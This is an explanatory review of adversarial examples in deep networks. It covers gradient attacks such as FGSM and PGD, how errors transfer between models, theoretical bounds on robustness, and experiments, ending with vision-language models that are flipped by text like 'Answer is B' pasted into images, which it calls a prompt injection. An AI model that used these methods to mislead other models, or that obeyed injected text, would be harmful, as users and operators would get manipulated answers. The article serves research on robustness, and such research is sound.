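# Small changes in latent features: how they alter the predictions of deep learning models, and whether the resulting errors transfer between models

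## What latent features, small perturbations and transfer mean

A deep learning model is a program that maps an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to an output, such as the name of an object or the next word, through a long chain of simple arithmetic steps. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the constants in those steps, adjusting them until the outputs match a large set of examples. These models recognise objects and write text well enough for daily use, but someone who knows how to look can often find a change to the input that is too slight for a person to see and makes the model give a wrong answer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) began the study of this error in deep networks and named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

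In the best-known case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon", as the reprint of the figure in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) shows. The figure involves only one network, but a second network will often misclassify such an altered image too. Goodfellow and colleagues report this even for models with a different design and for models trained on entirely separate data.

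### From an input to a label

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. In a typical design the first layer takes weighted sums of these numbers, adds a constant to each, and replaces negative results with zero. The list of numbers that comes out is the layer's hidden activation. The next layer does the same to that list, and so on. Szegedy and colleagues describe a network as a chain of such layers, each with its own weights. If $h_0$ stands for the input $x$, and $h_k$ for the hidden activation of layer number $k$, with weights $W_k$ and added constants $b_k$, then each link of the chain is:

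$$h_k = \max(0,\ W_k h_{k-1} + b_k)$$

A final set of weighted sums gives a score for each class ("panda", "gibbon" and so on), and the model predicts the class with the highest score.

Scores change continuously with the input, but the predicted label changes only when another class's score becomes the highest. You therefore can't tell from a changed label alone how sensitive the scores are, because the label can change after a large shift in the scores or after a tiny one in an image where the top two scores were already close.

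### Three things that go by the name of latent feature

A latent feature is a quantity that affects a prediction but nobody observes directly. Researchers use the term for at least three things, so the claim that tiny changes in latent features flip predictions has a different meaning for each.

Sometimes the phrase means a generative factor, a variable from which the input arises. A photograph of a school bus depends on where the bus stands, which way it faces and how the light falls, and the classifier receives none of these quantities, only the resulting pixels. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, put three-dimensional models of buses, taxis and other objects into a renderer (a program that draws a picture from a description of a scene) and varied the six numbers that fix an object's position and orientation. They found cases where a rotation of only 8 to 10 degrees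 produced a wrong label. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, treat the same idea in the abstract. A generator $g$ turns a vector $z$ of random numbers into an image, a classifier $f$ labels the image, and the distance to the nearest error is the length of the shortest change $r$ to the vector that alters the label:

$$r_Z = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(g(z+r)) \neq f(g(z))$$

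Eight degrees is a small rotation, but it moves the outline of a bus across many pixels, and a person comparing the original and rotated pictures can see the difference. This version of the claim is therefore about realistic variation, which need not be invisible.

Researchers who study the insides of language models usually use "latent features" to mean hidden activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations. If feature $i$ has direction $W_i$ and is present with strength $x_i$, the layer holds the sum of all the $x_i W_i$. Its stock example uses word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a model. The vector for "king", minus that for "man", plus that for "woman", gives approximately the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender has its own direction. To test sensitivity to changes in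 hidden activations, an experimenter stops the computation at some layer, adds a vector to the activation and runs the remaining layers. The result shows how sensitive those remaining layers are. There may be no input that produces the altered activation, in which case an outsider who controls only the input could not exploit the weakness. Conversely, the later layers may tolerate small changes while the earlier ones amplify a faint change in the pixels into a large one.

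In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not at right angles to each other. Measuring one feature along its direction then also picks up part of every overlapping feature present in the same input. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect interference. In one of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, five features share two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. If the pentagon is regular and the directions have unit length, a feature at strength 1 registers as about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction.

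The third usage, non-robust feature, comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a label $y$ that is either $+1$ or $-1$, and call any function $f$ from inputs to numbers a feature, scaled so that its mean is zero and its variance one. A feature is useful if it goes with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has applied the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ to every input. In symbols, for some $\rho > 0$ and $\gamma > 0$:

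$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the left-hand condition but fails the right-hand one. Suppose a faint grain is slightly more common in photographs of cats than of dogs, so that the average on the left is 0.2. If the allowed perturbation can shift the measured grain by 0.5 in either direction, an adversary can lower the average to $-0.3$, so that the grain indicates the wrong animal.

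Non-robust features are therefore extremely sensitive by definition, but it takes evidence to show that ordinary data contain them and that trained models rely on them. The definition also depends on which perturbations are allowed, so a feature can be robust under one limit on perturbation size but not under a larger one.

The three usages overlap. A network may well compute a non-robust feature in its hidden activations, and Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of the second-to-last layer as the features that a deep classifier uses. But an adversarial example does not prove that a non-robust feature caused it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes a class of "adversarial bugs", which do not directly use such features and look more like blind spots of one set of weights.

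### How small is small

A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of numbers as long as the input, and there is more than one way to boil that list down to a size. Two norms do most of the work in this literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2} \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

The L2 norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is its straight-line length. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, regardless of how many others change. A perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits an attack to perturbations with $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$ in one of these norms.

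The L-infinity and L2 norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. Shifting every number by $1/255$, one step of an 8-bit file, gives an L-infinity norm of about 0.004 and an L2 norm of about 1.5. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 gives 1 in both norms, so the faint change to the whole image is larger by L2 but smaller by L-infinity. A perturbation budget is therefore meaningful only if its norm is named, and neither norm measures what people see. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses L-infinity budgets and leaves fuller notions of perceptual similarity to later research.

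The size of a "small" change also varies considerably between papers. For the panda, Goodfellow and colleagues could argue that a sensible classifier should ignore any change below the precision of the image file. For handwritten digits, they allowed changes of 0.25, a quarter of the full range, because people can still read the digits. Requiring only that the correct answer stay the same is a weaker standard than requiring the change to be invisible. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports root mean square deviation, which is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of inputs. The average in its main comparison of networks is about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255, so those results concern changes much larger than one step.

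The units also differ for the other kinds of latent feature. A budget for pose is in degrees, and a budget for a hidden activation is a length that is meaningful only relative to the length of the activation.

### How to find a perturbation

Random noise within the budget usually has little effect, because the small effects of its many components mostly cancel. An attacker instead chooses the components so that their effects add up, using the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is high when a model with weights $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ of an input $x$ a low probability. After training has adjusted the weights to lower the loss, an attack keeps them fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

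The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the input goes up. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues keeps only the sign of each entry and spends the whole L-infinity budget in one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

This version is untargeted because any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong label $t$ in advance and changes the input to lower the loss for that label: $x' = x - \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

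A model with two inputs illustrates the step. Let the model compute the score $4x_1 - 3x_2$ and answer $+1$ when the score is positive and $-1$ when it is negative. The input $(0.5,\ 0.6)$ has the score $2.0 - 1.8 = 0.2$, so the answer is $+1$, which we take to be correct. The usual loss for such a model is $\log(1 + e^{-y \cdot \text{score}})$, and its gradient at this input is about $(-1.80,\ 1.35)$, with signs $(-1,\ +1)$. With a budget of $\epsilon = 0.05$, the step moves each number by 0.05 in the direction of its sign. The new input is $(0.45,\ 0.65)$, and its score is $1.80 - 1.95 = -0.15$, so the answer changes to $-1$. Raising both numbers by 0.05 would have used the same budget but moved the score to 0.25, further from an error.

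Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead of a single large one. After each step of size $\alpha$ it moves the input back to the nearest point within the budget, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $t$ now counts steps. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.03$, the first step leads to $(0.47,\ 0.63)$, where the score is already $-0.01$. The second would lead to $(0.44,\ 0.66)$, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to $(0.45,\ 0.65)$. Both methods end at the same point because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere in a linear model, so the single-step method already finds the worst case. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and repeated steps generally find worse errors than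 a single one. Mądry and colleagues also restart the search from many random points within the budget. Even if every search fails, the budget may still contain a perturbation that causes an error.

### What it means for a flaw to transfer

All of these formulas need the gradient, and therefore the weights. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can compute a perturbation on their own source model and hope that it also works on the target. This is the practical reason for studying transfer. However, "flawed outputs transfer" can mean four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

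In the weakest sense, an error transfers if a second model, the target, also gets the altered input wrong, whatever wrong answer it gives. An error on an altered image is not evidence of transfer if the target already misclassified the original, so Liu and colleagues used only images that all five of their networks classified correctly. They report the target's accuracy on the altered images, so lower accuracy means more transfer.

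A stronger definition of transfer requires the second model to give the same wrong answer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reserves the term "targeted transferability" for this. Liu and colleagues instead require the target model to give the label the attacker chose beforehand. The measured rate of agreement can depend heavily on which examples are counted. When Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples for a deep network and gave them to a shallow one, the shallow network gave the same wrong label on 54.6% of the examples the deep network had misclassified. Among the examples both had misclassified, the figure was 84.6%. Agreement also depends on the number of classes. Two models that both misclassify an example must agree if there are only two classes, but they would almost never agree if each picked at random among the 999 wrong labels of a thousand-class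 problem.

Two models can also err on the same unaltered inputs. If each model errs on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, both will err on about 1%. A rate well above that points to a shared cause, perhaps similar training data or inputs that are hard for any model.

Finally, a model that learns from another model's outputs may inherit its flaws. If a teacher model labels every husky in snow as a wolf, a student trained on those labels will probably make the same mistake. This kind of transfer happens through the training data and requires no perturbation.

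Two networks can take the same image file as input, but their hidden activations are not directly comparable. Layers in different models often have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the coordinates can differ. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible linear transformation to word embeddings and undo it in the weights that follow, which produces a model that behaves identically but has entirely different coordinates. A vector computed in one model's coordinates would then have a different effect in the other's, so a test of transfer between activations first needs a way to translate from one model to the other.

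### The two claims

The sensitivity claim is that a small change to an input or a latent feature can flip a deep learning model's prediction, given a stated size limit and a stated kind of latent feature. One example, such as the panda image, is enough to show that this can happen. How serious the problem is depends on the share of inputs for which such a change exists, and on whether random changes of the same size do comparable damage.

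The transfer claim is that the resulting errors also appear in models other than the source model. It needs its own baseline, which is how often the target model errs on the same inputs without the perturbation and with random noise of equal size. Either claim could hold without the other. A small perturbation may cause errors in one network because of its particular weights and leave another network unaffected, and two networks may share an error that only a large, obvious change causes.

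## Mathematical results on how small a change can suffice

Theorists have tried to explain why perturbations that flip a prediction can be so small, and how common they are. Some analyze models simple enough to solve exactly, while others make an assumption about the data and prove a limit that holds for every classifier, regardless of how it is trained. Both kinds of result depend mainly on the number of dimensions.

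### Many tiny changes that add up

The simplest explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, needs only a weighted sum. A linear model with weights $w$ gives an input $x$ the score $w \cdot x$, and a perturbation $\eta$ changes that score by $w \cdot \eta$. Within an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every number by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign:

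$$w \cdot (x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)) = w \cdot x + \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = w \cdot x + \epsilon m n$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget limits the change to each input separately, so it does not depend on $n$, but the shift in the score grows in proportion to $n$.

Suppose a linear model scores a colour image made up of 150,528 numbers, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and every number changes by 1/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. The aligned perturbation moves the score about 388 times as far as a typical random one, although both are the same size in the L-infinity and L2 norms.

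Whether a shift of 5.9 flips the prediction depends on how far the score was from the boundary. If half the weights are negative, an image that matched the weights perfectly would score about 750, and a shift of 5.9 would not flip its prediction. The argument therefore shows that a linear model with many inputs can have adversarial examples, but whether a particular model has them must be measured. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images perturbed by 0.25 per pixel.

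They hypothesized that the argument extends to deep networks. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train, so a perturbation that is optimal against a linear model should also cause errors in a deep network. The success of the one-step gradient attack supports this hypothesis, and *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted".

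*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) then tested the premise of the linear explanation. A network whose layers replace negative numbers with zero is exactly linear inside each of many small regions of input space. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial copy would lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that a line towards the adversarial copy crosses more borders than a line in a random direction. This refutes the strict version of the explanation, but a looser version may survive, since neighbouring regions can have similar slopes, and the effects of small changes would then still add up.

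### A limit for every classifier

The linear argument does not rule out a robust network. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves cite the universal approximation theorem, by which a large enough network can represent a function that stays constant around each training image. Fawzi and colleagues asked whether any function, learned or designed, could resist small changes. In their set-up, a generator $g$ makes images from latent vectors $z$, and a classifier $f$ labels the images. Each latent vector consists of $d$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The labels divide the latent space into regions, one for each predicted class. They also assume that the generator is smooth, meaning that nearby latent vectors give nearby images: $\|g(z) - g(z')\| \leq \omega(\|z - z'\|_2)$ for some increasing function $\omega$. In the simplest case $\omega(t) = Lt$, so a latent step of length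 $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$.

The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which concerns how fast a region grows when you thicken it. Write $\Phi(a)$ for the probability that a standard normal number falls below $a$. Suppose that a region $A$ of latent space has probability $\Phi(a)$, and let $A_\eta$ be the region together with every point within distance $\eta$ of it. Then

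$$P(A_\eta) \geq \Phi(a + \eta)$$

A half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) grows exactly this fast, and every other shape with the same probability grows at least as fast.

Suppose two classes, "cat" and "dog", each cover half of the latent space by probability, so $a = 0$ for the dog region. Thickening that region by 2 gives a region of probability at least $\Phi(2) \approx 0.977$, so at least 47.7% of all points are cats within distance 2 of a dog. By symmetry, at least another 47.7% are dogs within distance 2 of a cat. Therefore, for at least 95% of points, some latent change of length 2 or less flips the prediction. This argument uses no property of $f$ except the size of its classes.

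Theorem 1 of Fawzi and colleagues repeats this for each of $K$ classes and adds up the results. Let $a_{\neq i}$ be the number for which $\Phi(a_{\neq i})$ equals the probability of all classes other than $i$. The share of images that some other generated image within distance $\eta$ would flip is then

$$P(r_{\text{in}}(x) \leq \eta) \geq \sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big( \Phi(a_{\neq i} + \omega^{-1}(\eta)) - \Phi(a_{\neq i}) \Big)$$

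If no class covers more than half of the data, a simpler and slightly weaker bound follows. For the shortest latent change $r_Z$ it reads

$$P(r_Z \leq \eta) \geq 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/2}$$

With $\eta = 2$, the right-hand side is 0.83. A typical vector in a 1,000-dimensional latent space has a length of about 31.6, so for at least 83% of points, a change of about 6% of that length is enough to alter the predicted class.

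The bound does not depend on the dimension $d$, but $d$ matters because a typical latent vector gets longer as dimensions are added, while its distance to the boundary need not grow. If a flat boundary separates cats from dogs, only the coordinate perpendicular to it affects the distance, and that coordinate is usually between −2 and 2. The other 999 coordinates make the vector longer without moving it away from the boundary. A latent change of length 1 can flip the prediction for at least 68% of points when there are two equal classes, and this minimum rises to 89% when there are ten.

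The bound on $r_Z$ holds even if the generator $g$ is not smooth, because the calculation uses $g$ only to label latent points and the isoperimetric inequality holds for regions of any shape. Smoothness is needed to convert a latent distance into an image distance, since without it a short latent step may produce an obviously different picture. With $\omega(t) = Lt$, the latent step of length 2 changes the image by at most $2L$. This is small only if $L$ is small compared with $\sqrt{d}$, after scaling so that images and latent vectors have the same average length.

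For two classes, the latent bound from Theorem 1 is exact when the boundary is flat in latent space. No classifier with classes of the same size can be more robust, and one with a more intricate boundary can be far less robust. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a checkerboard, in which neighbouring unit cells of the latent space belong to opposite classes. In 1,000 dimensions, a latent change of length 0.01 can flip the predicted class of more than 99.99% of points with the checkerboard, but less than 1% with a flat boundary. The image version of the bound is exact only if the smoothness inequality is also an equality.

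The results above concern only images that the generator can produce. If an attacker can also use images outside this set, the shortest perturbation that changes the label is never longer than the shortest one that stays within the set, but it need not be much shorter. Fawzi and colleagues modify a classifier so that it first replaces any input with the nearest generated image and then labels that image. Changing the modified classifier's label takes an unrestricted perturbation at least half as long as the shortest one that stays among generated images and changes the original classifier's label.

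A changed prediction is not always a mistake. If a latent step turns an image of a cat into one of a dog, the label should change. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes theorems about changed predictions from theorems about reaching the error region, the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. It summarises a theorem of the second kind, which Mahloujifar and colleagues proved for any imperfect classifier on sufficiently concentrated data.

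Suppose that a classifier errs on 1% of latent points, so that $a \approx -2.33$. By the Gaussian inequality, at least 95% of points then lie within 3.97 of an error. In 1,000 dimensions, that distance is about an eighth of the typical length of a latent vector. Cutting the error rate tenfold, to 0.1%, raises the distance only to 4.74, so on data like these, higher accuracy alone adds very little robustness.

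### One perturbation that changes two answers

Fawzi and colleagues also proved a theorem about transfer. Let two classifiers $f$ and $h$ disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the data, and let no class of $f$ cover more than $\tfrac{1}{2} - \delta$. Then the share of images for which one and the same perturbation, of length at most $\eta$, changes both answers is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\delta$$

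With 5% disagreement and $\eta = 2L$, this gives $0.83 - 0.10 = 0.73$, so at least 73% of images have a shared perturbation of length $2L$ or less, provided that no class of $f$ exceeds 45% of the data.

The proof starts with a class such as "cat" and the set of latent points that neither classifier labels "cat". This set makes up at least half of the space, so by the isoperimetric inequality, most of the remaining points lie within a short distance of it. If both classifiers label an image "cat", moving to the nearest point in the set changes both labels. The term $2\delta$ accounts for images on which the classifiers already disagreed. The proof does not require the two models to share a design or a training set, which is consistent with the early reports of transfer between quite different models.

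The theorem establishes that a shared perturbation exists, but an attacker who has access only to $f$ may find a different one. Suppose that near some image, $f$ changes its answer after a step of length 1 to the north, and $h$ after a step of length 1 to the east. A step of length 1.41 to the north-east changes both answers, but the shortest attack on $f$ goes due north and leaves $h$ unaffected. The theorem also allows the two models to give different wrong answers. It applies to a change in an image that both models receive, and does not extend to activation perturbations, because two networks can represent the same information in rotated coordinates.

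### Why random noise seldom finds the error

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured how often random noise causes an error in images that have one close by. For each correctly classified image, they followed the gradient of the loss in a straight line, up to an L2 length of 5, and recorded the shortest step that changed the label. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each image whose label had changed, using perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as that step.

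| Test images and model | Images that a chosen change flips | Of those, flipped by any of 2,000 random changes: 2 times as long | 5 times as long | 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs), two classes at a time | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), two classes at a time | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs, two classes at a time | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
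| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), ResNet50 | 94.2% | virtually none | virtually none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.1% | virtually none | virtually none | 1.4% |

The figures for the two-class tasks are medians over several pairs of classes. In each random column, an image counts as flipped if at least one of the 2,000 attempts succeeded, so a single random change is much less likely to flip an image than the table suggests. For example, noise flipped one cat picture in only 83 of the 2,000 attempts.

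The explanation is the same cancellation as in the linear example. Suppose that a flat decision boundary lies at distance $\epsilon$ from an input with $n$ numbers, and draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the input. Sutton and colleagues prove that the noise crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

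Noise of length $\delta$ spreads over all $n$ directions, so only about $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ of that length points towards the boundary. With 150,528 inputs, noise ten times as long as the chosen perturbation typically goes less than 3% of the way to the boundary.

This formula correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but its success rates are far lower than those in the table. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs per image, it predicts about one success in ten million at ten times the length, yet 2,000 attempts changed the predictions for about 40% of the images. One likely reason is that the attack searched along a single line and so overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were half the recorded one, about 0.3% of random changes would cross a flat boundary, or several in every 2,000. Curved boundaries may explain some of the remaining difference.

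Sutton and colleagues also built a model that has all the observed properties. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. The balls' centres are $2\epsilon$ apart, and a flat boundary runs halfway between them. The balls overlap heavily when $\epsilon$ is small. But in high dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre, so nearly every point is about $\epsilon$ from the boundary, on the correct side.

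With $\epsilon = 0.05$, 150,528 dimensions and classes spread evenly through their balls, the classifier is almost never wrong, yet a chosen change of length 0.1 flips practically every point. For random noise 25 times as long (length 2.5), the paper's bound is about 2 in 10 million. In a variant where the two classes touch, random noise flips a fixed share of points however many dimensions there are. The small gap that keeps typical points clear of the boundary is therefore also why random tests miss the weakness.

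Adding noise during training doesn't protect networks well either. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell aeroplanes from cars while adding noise of up to 1, the full range of pixel values, to every pixel. Test accuracy fell from 96.5% to 84.0%, and a chosen change still altered the prediction for 74% of the correctly classified images, compared with 87% without the noise training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found that, on handwritten digits, a network trained with random noise misclassified 86% of adversarial examples, compared with 18% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

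### Whether real images meet the assumptions

The theorems of Fawzi and colleagues hold for data generated from a Gaussian latent space, and photographs are not generated this way. Their paper also shows that if a generator's images approximate the real distribution, a similar bound holds for the average image, though the approximation error weakens it. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the approach to a wider family of distributions, which includes the output of any smooth generator fed with Gaussian noise.

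To see how close real networks come to the limit, Fawzi and colleagues trained a generator with 100 latent dimensions on CIFAR-10. By their bound, a change of at most 1.6% of the typical latent length is enough to change any classifier's prediction on a quarter of the images. The networks they tested needed changes of 0.25% to 0.36%, so the bound is within a factor of about seven. The gap is far wider in image space, where the bound is 10% of the image's norm. Two ordinary networks failed on a quarter of the images at about 0.02%, and a network trained on adversarial examples failed at 0.2%. Part of the gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. Even so, these networks fail at changes far smaller than the bound, so the theorem can't be the main reason for their weakness.

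The bound holds for any way of sorting images into classes, including a person's. If human vision is robust to small changes, natural images can't come from a generator that is both smooth and very high-dimensional. A generator with 100 latent dimensions creates no conflict, because a step of length 2 is a fifth of the typical latent vector's length and may well produce a visible change. With 10,000 dimensions, the same step would be only a fiftieth of the typical length. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that realistic generators probably have few dimensions or are not smooth, though they note that the robustness of human vision is open to question.

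A generator can be non-smooth, for example if it uses a separate function for each class. A short latent step across the border between "cat" and "dog" can then change the image completely. For this reason, *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) argues that the theory of Fawzi and colleagues cannot apply to images that lie on a low-dimensional, non-smooth surface.

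Another theorem, by Shafahi and colleagues, does without a generator. As Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues present it, each class is spread over the cube of all possible images, with a density of at most $U$ times the uniform one. If the classifier assigns a class less than half of the cube, an image from that class is either misclassified already or flips within L2 distance $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least

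$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi \epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

For $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound is 99.3%. A change of length 1, spread evenly over 150,528 numbers, is about 0.0026 per number, less than one step of an 8-bit file. But real photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the cube, which makes $U$ enormous. If a class fits into a share $2^{-n}$ of the cube, the bound guarantees nothing until $\epsilon$ reaches about 182, an average change of 0.47 per number on a scale from 0 to 1, which could turn most pictures into uniform grey.

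Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether real images satisfy the assumptions of the theorems of inevitability. They shrank high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes, which varied the number of inputs but kept the subject the same. As resolution rose, each class filled an exponentially smaller share of the space. The theorems assume that this does not happen, so their proofs do not apply here. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if classes are localised in this way, though localisation does not guarantee one. Yet attacks became easier as resolution rose, as the theorems of inevitability predict, across many kinds of network, including networks built for robustness. Forcing one chosen wrong label required only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference shrank as resolution rose.

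*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which presents the geometric bound for data on a high-dimensional sphere, also concludes that the bound likely does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. It adds that a robust classifier may exist but that the available training algorithms may fail to find it. Researchers still use geometric assumptions of this type for other purposes. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need more parameters than fitting the data requires. It explains that a central earlier proof in this area depends on isoperimetry, the property that makes any sizeable region grow to cover nearly all of a high-dimensional space.

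Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect of dimension comes mainly from the data or from the design of the networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) gives some support to the second possibility, since it proves that adversarial examples exist for convolutional networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so their weakness can't come from learned patterns. Training may still add other causes, possibly including superposition.

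## Experiments that change images or the factors that generate them

Theorems can show that small damaging changes exist, but finding out how small they are takes a trained network and a search. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and looked for the shortest change $r$ that makes a network answer $l$, while keeping every pixel value of $x + r$ between 0 and 1. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they minimised a sum of two costs instead:

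$$c\,|r| + \text{loss}(x + r,\ l)$$

The first term penalises the size of the change, and the second is the loss for the chosen wrong label. A large $c$ keeps the change small but may not make the model predict that label, so they repeated the search with different values of $c$ to find a small change that did.

They tested this on small classifiers of handwritten digits, on AlexNet (a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes), and on a car detector built on a network with about a billion weights. It worked on every image they tried. For AlexNet, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per colour value (root mean square) on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps in an 8-bit file. AlexNet labelled the altered pictures in their published sample "ostrich".

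The digit networks with two hidden layers needed a change of about 0.06, roughly nine times as much. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in these networks, although it was larger than the chosen changes. Noise of 1.0 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. Among linear classifiers, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the necessary change from 0.062 to 0.14, but it also raised the error rate on the training images from 6.7% to 21.2%.

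### How far a change can grow between layers

Szegedy and colleagues also asked where in the network a faint change could become a large one. If $\phi_k$ is the function that layer $k$ computes, its Lipschitz constant $L_k$ is a limit on how much the layer can stretch any change:

$$\|\phi_k(x) - \phi_k(x+r)\| \leq L_k \|r\|$$

Replacing negative numbers with zero never increases the distance between two vectors, so $L_k$ is at most the largest factor by which the layer's weights stretch any vector. Multiplying the limits of all the layers gives a limit for the network. For AlexNet's eight layers, the limits are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, which multiply to about 790,000, ignoring the network's normalisation steps.

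This product can greatly overstate the real growth, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a limit of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave positive inputs unchanged.

A large limit therefore doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a small enough one would rule them out. AlexNet's limit is far too large to do so. If the top two scores differ by 10, the limit guarantees only that no change with an L2 norm below about 0.000009 can flip the label. The search found changes for AlexNet with an L2 norm of around 2.5.

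### Answers that hold while activations move

AlexNet is long obsolete, so it matters whether newer models make more stable predictions. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. The models come from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3 families and have between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters.

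Most of the changes, such as a sideways shift of up to 16 pixels or a 30-degree rotation, could occur without an attacker. For multiple-choice questions, Wani and colleagues took the option with the highest log-probability as the model's answer. A flip means that the model gives different answers for the altered image and the original, whether or not either answer is correct. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench, a set of questions about images.

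| Change to the image | Altered copies that flip | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift, up to 16 pixels | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping, up to 16 pixels | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Shrinking to 90% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Text such as "Answer is B" | 19.2% | 23.9% |
| Random text of the same size | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| Empty box of the same size | 4.3% | 4.4% |
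| Any of these | 7.9% | 37.6% |

The text always named an option that the model had not chosen. Random text of the same size did much less damage, so most of the effect probably comes from the model following the text as an instruction. Wani and colleagues themselves call it a prompt injection.

Judging by the last row, some images seem much more fragile than others. Each image had at least 24 altered copies. If each copy had an independent 7.9% chance of flipping, more than 85% of images would have flipped at least once, but only 37.6% did.

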